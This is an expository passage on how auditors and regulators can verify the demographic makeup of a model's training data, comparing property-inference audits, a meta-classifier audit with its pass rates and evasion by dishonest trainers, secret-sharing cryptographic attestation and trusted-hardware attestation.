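Sometimes a dataset's owner wants to hide a property that the public has good reason to know. A regulator may require that a medical model be trained on data from enough women, or a customer may doubt a vendor's claim that its data were balanced. *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (Duddu, Das and colleagues, 2023) cites draft American and European laws that would require developers to ensure that their training data are representative or to record how representative they are. The drafts included no method for checking this.

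An auditor can try property inference. Juarez, Yeom and Fredrikson adapted it to black-box audits for group distribution shifts, which test whether a group's share of the training data differs from an even split. Such an audit needs only queries to the model, so a journalist or researcher could do it without the company's help. But like the passive attack, it has difficulty detecting small differences, so it might expose a training set with almost no women but miss one with 40%.

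Duddu and colleagues gave the auditor more access, reasoning that a trainer who wants approval will cooperate. Their auditor receives the model's parameters and uses a meta-classifier to decide whether the training data had the required share. The meta-classifier reads only the first layer, which tends to reveal the most. The researchers set the threshold so that 5% of the models that should fail would pass, then measured how many honest trainers passed.

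| Training data | Requirement | Values that count as meeting it | Honest trainers who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 20% women | 20–30% | 96% |
| Hand X-rays | 50% women | 40–60% | 53% |
| Census records | No women | 0% | 100% |
| Census records | 50% women | 40–60% | 13% |
| Census records | 50% white people | 40–60% | 10% |
| Citation network | 9 links per paper | 9–10 | 100% |
| Citation network | 11 links per paper | 10–12 | 24% |

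The test works best at extreme proportions and worst near an even split, which a regulator would be most likely to require.

A dishonest trainer can also fool the meta-classifier. Duddu and colleagues did this by adding small, purpose-built changes to a model's first layer, then retraining the other layers to restore accuracy. In the citation experiments, every altered model passed. Training the meta-classifier on altered models reduced the pass rate to zero for citations, but up to 25% of altered X-ray models and 35% of altered census models still passed under some requirements. Duddu and colleagues nevertheless consider the problem solved.

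### Proving a property without showing the data

Cryptography can replace the statistical guess with a calculation on the data. In the version by Duddu and colleagues, the trainer splits every value x into two random-looking parts that satisfy

x = x₁ + x₂ (mod Q)

and sends one part to each of two independent servers. Suppose Q is 100 and three records have the values 1, 0 and 1, where 1 means "woman". The trainer could split them into 37 and 64, 82 and 18, and 5 and 96. The first server adds 37, 82 and 5 to get 124, which is 24 modulo 100. The second adds 64, 18 and 96 to get 178, which is 78. Together, 24 and 78 make 102, or 2 modulo 100, the correct number of women. Neither server learns anything about a single record unless they share their parts.

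Counting this way takes few resources, but it doesn't prove that the trainer used these records to build the model. The servers therefore also have to train the model on the split data. For networks with few layers, this took 18 to 35 minutes and required the servers to exchange 229 to 1,438 gigabytes. The check makes no statistical errors if the servers follow the protocol and do not collude.

Duddu and colleagues suggest saving money by using the meta-classifier first and letting rejected trainers appeal to the cryptographic check. This works well for requirements near the extremes. But if the requirement is a 50% share of women in the census data, 87% of honest trainers would have to appeal, so most of the cost would remain. The auditor could instead set the threshold so that few honest trainers fail, then check a random sample of those who pass.

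Trainers can also use trusted hardware to prove properties of a dataset. *Laminator* (2024) describes a system that measures a property of the training data, such as the ratio of men to women, and signs the result together with a hash, or checksum, of the dataset. The auditor also needs proof that the model was trained on the dataset with that hash. Duddu and colleagues had considered trusted hardware but thought it would be difficult to deploy.

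Neither method can detect false records. A trainer could label some men as women before the calculation starts, and the proof would still be valid even though the count was wrong. An auditor would still need to compare a sample of the records with the people they describe.

### Hiding and auditing at the same time

An auditor who only queries a model is in the same position as an attacker, so a defence that reduces every adversary's advantage to zero does the same to the auditor's. A partial defence can be worse, because it can mislead her. For example, with the alignment defence of Huang and colleagues, a language model trained mostly on men's records could pass an audit that counts its outputs.

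Attestation avoids this conflict because the evidence comes from the data instead of the model's behaviour. A trainer can prove that between 40% and 60% of the records belong to women without disclosing anything about age, income or the exact share. But this holds only if the auditor receives nothing else, and in both methods that Duddu and colleagues tested, she also gets the model's parameters, which she could use to look for other properties. To prevent this, the trainer would have to withhold the parameters or defend the model before handing it over. Any defence that changes the parameters would have to be part of the training that the proof covers, because otherwise the proof would describe a different model.

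Resampling can sometimes satisfy both the company and the regulator. A company that always trains on equal numbers of men and women can prove this to a regulator without revealing who its customers are. Resampling doesn't help if the regulator wants to know about the company itself, such as whether it employs enough older people, because the proof would then have to cover the original personnel records, including any the company removed when resampling.
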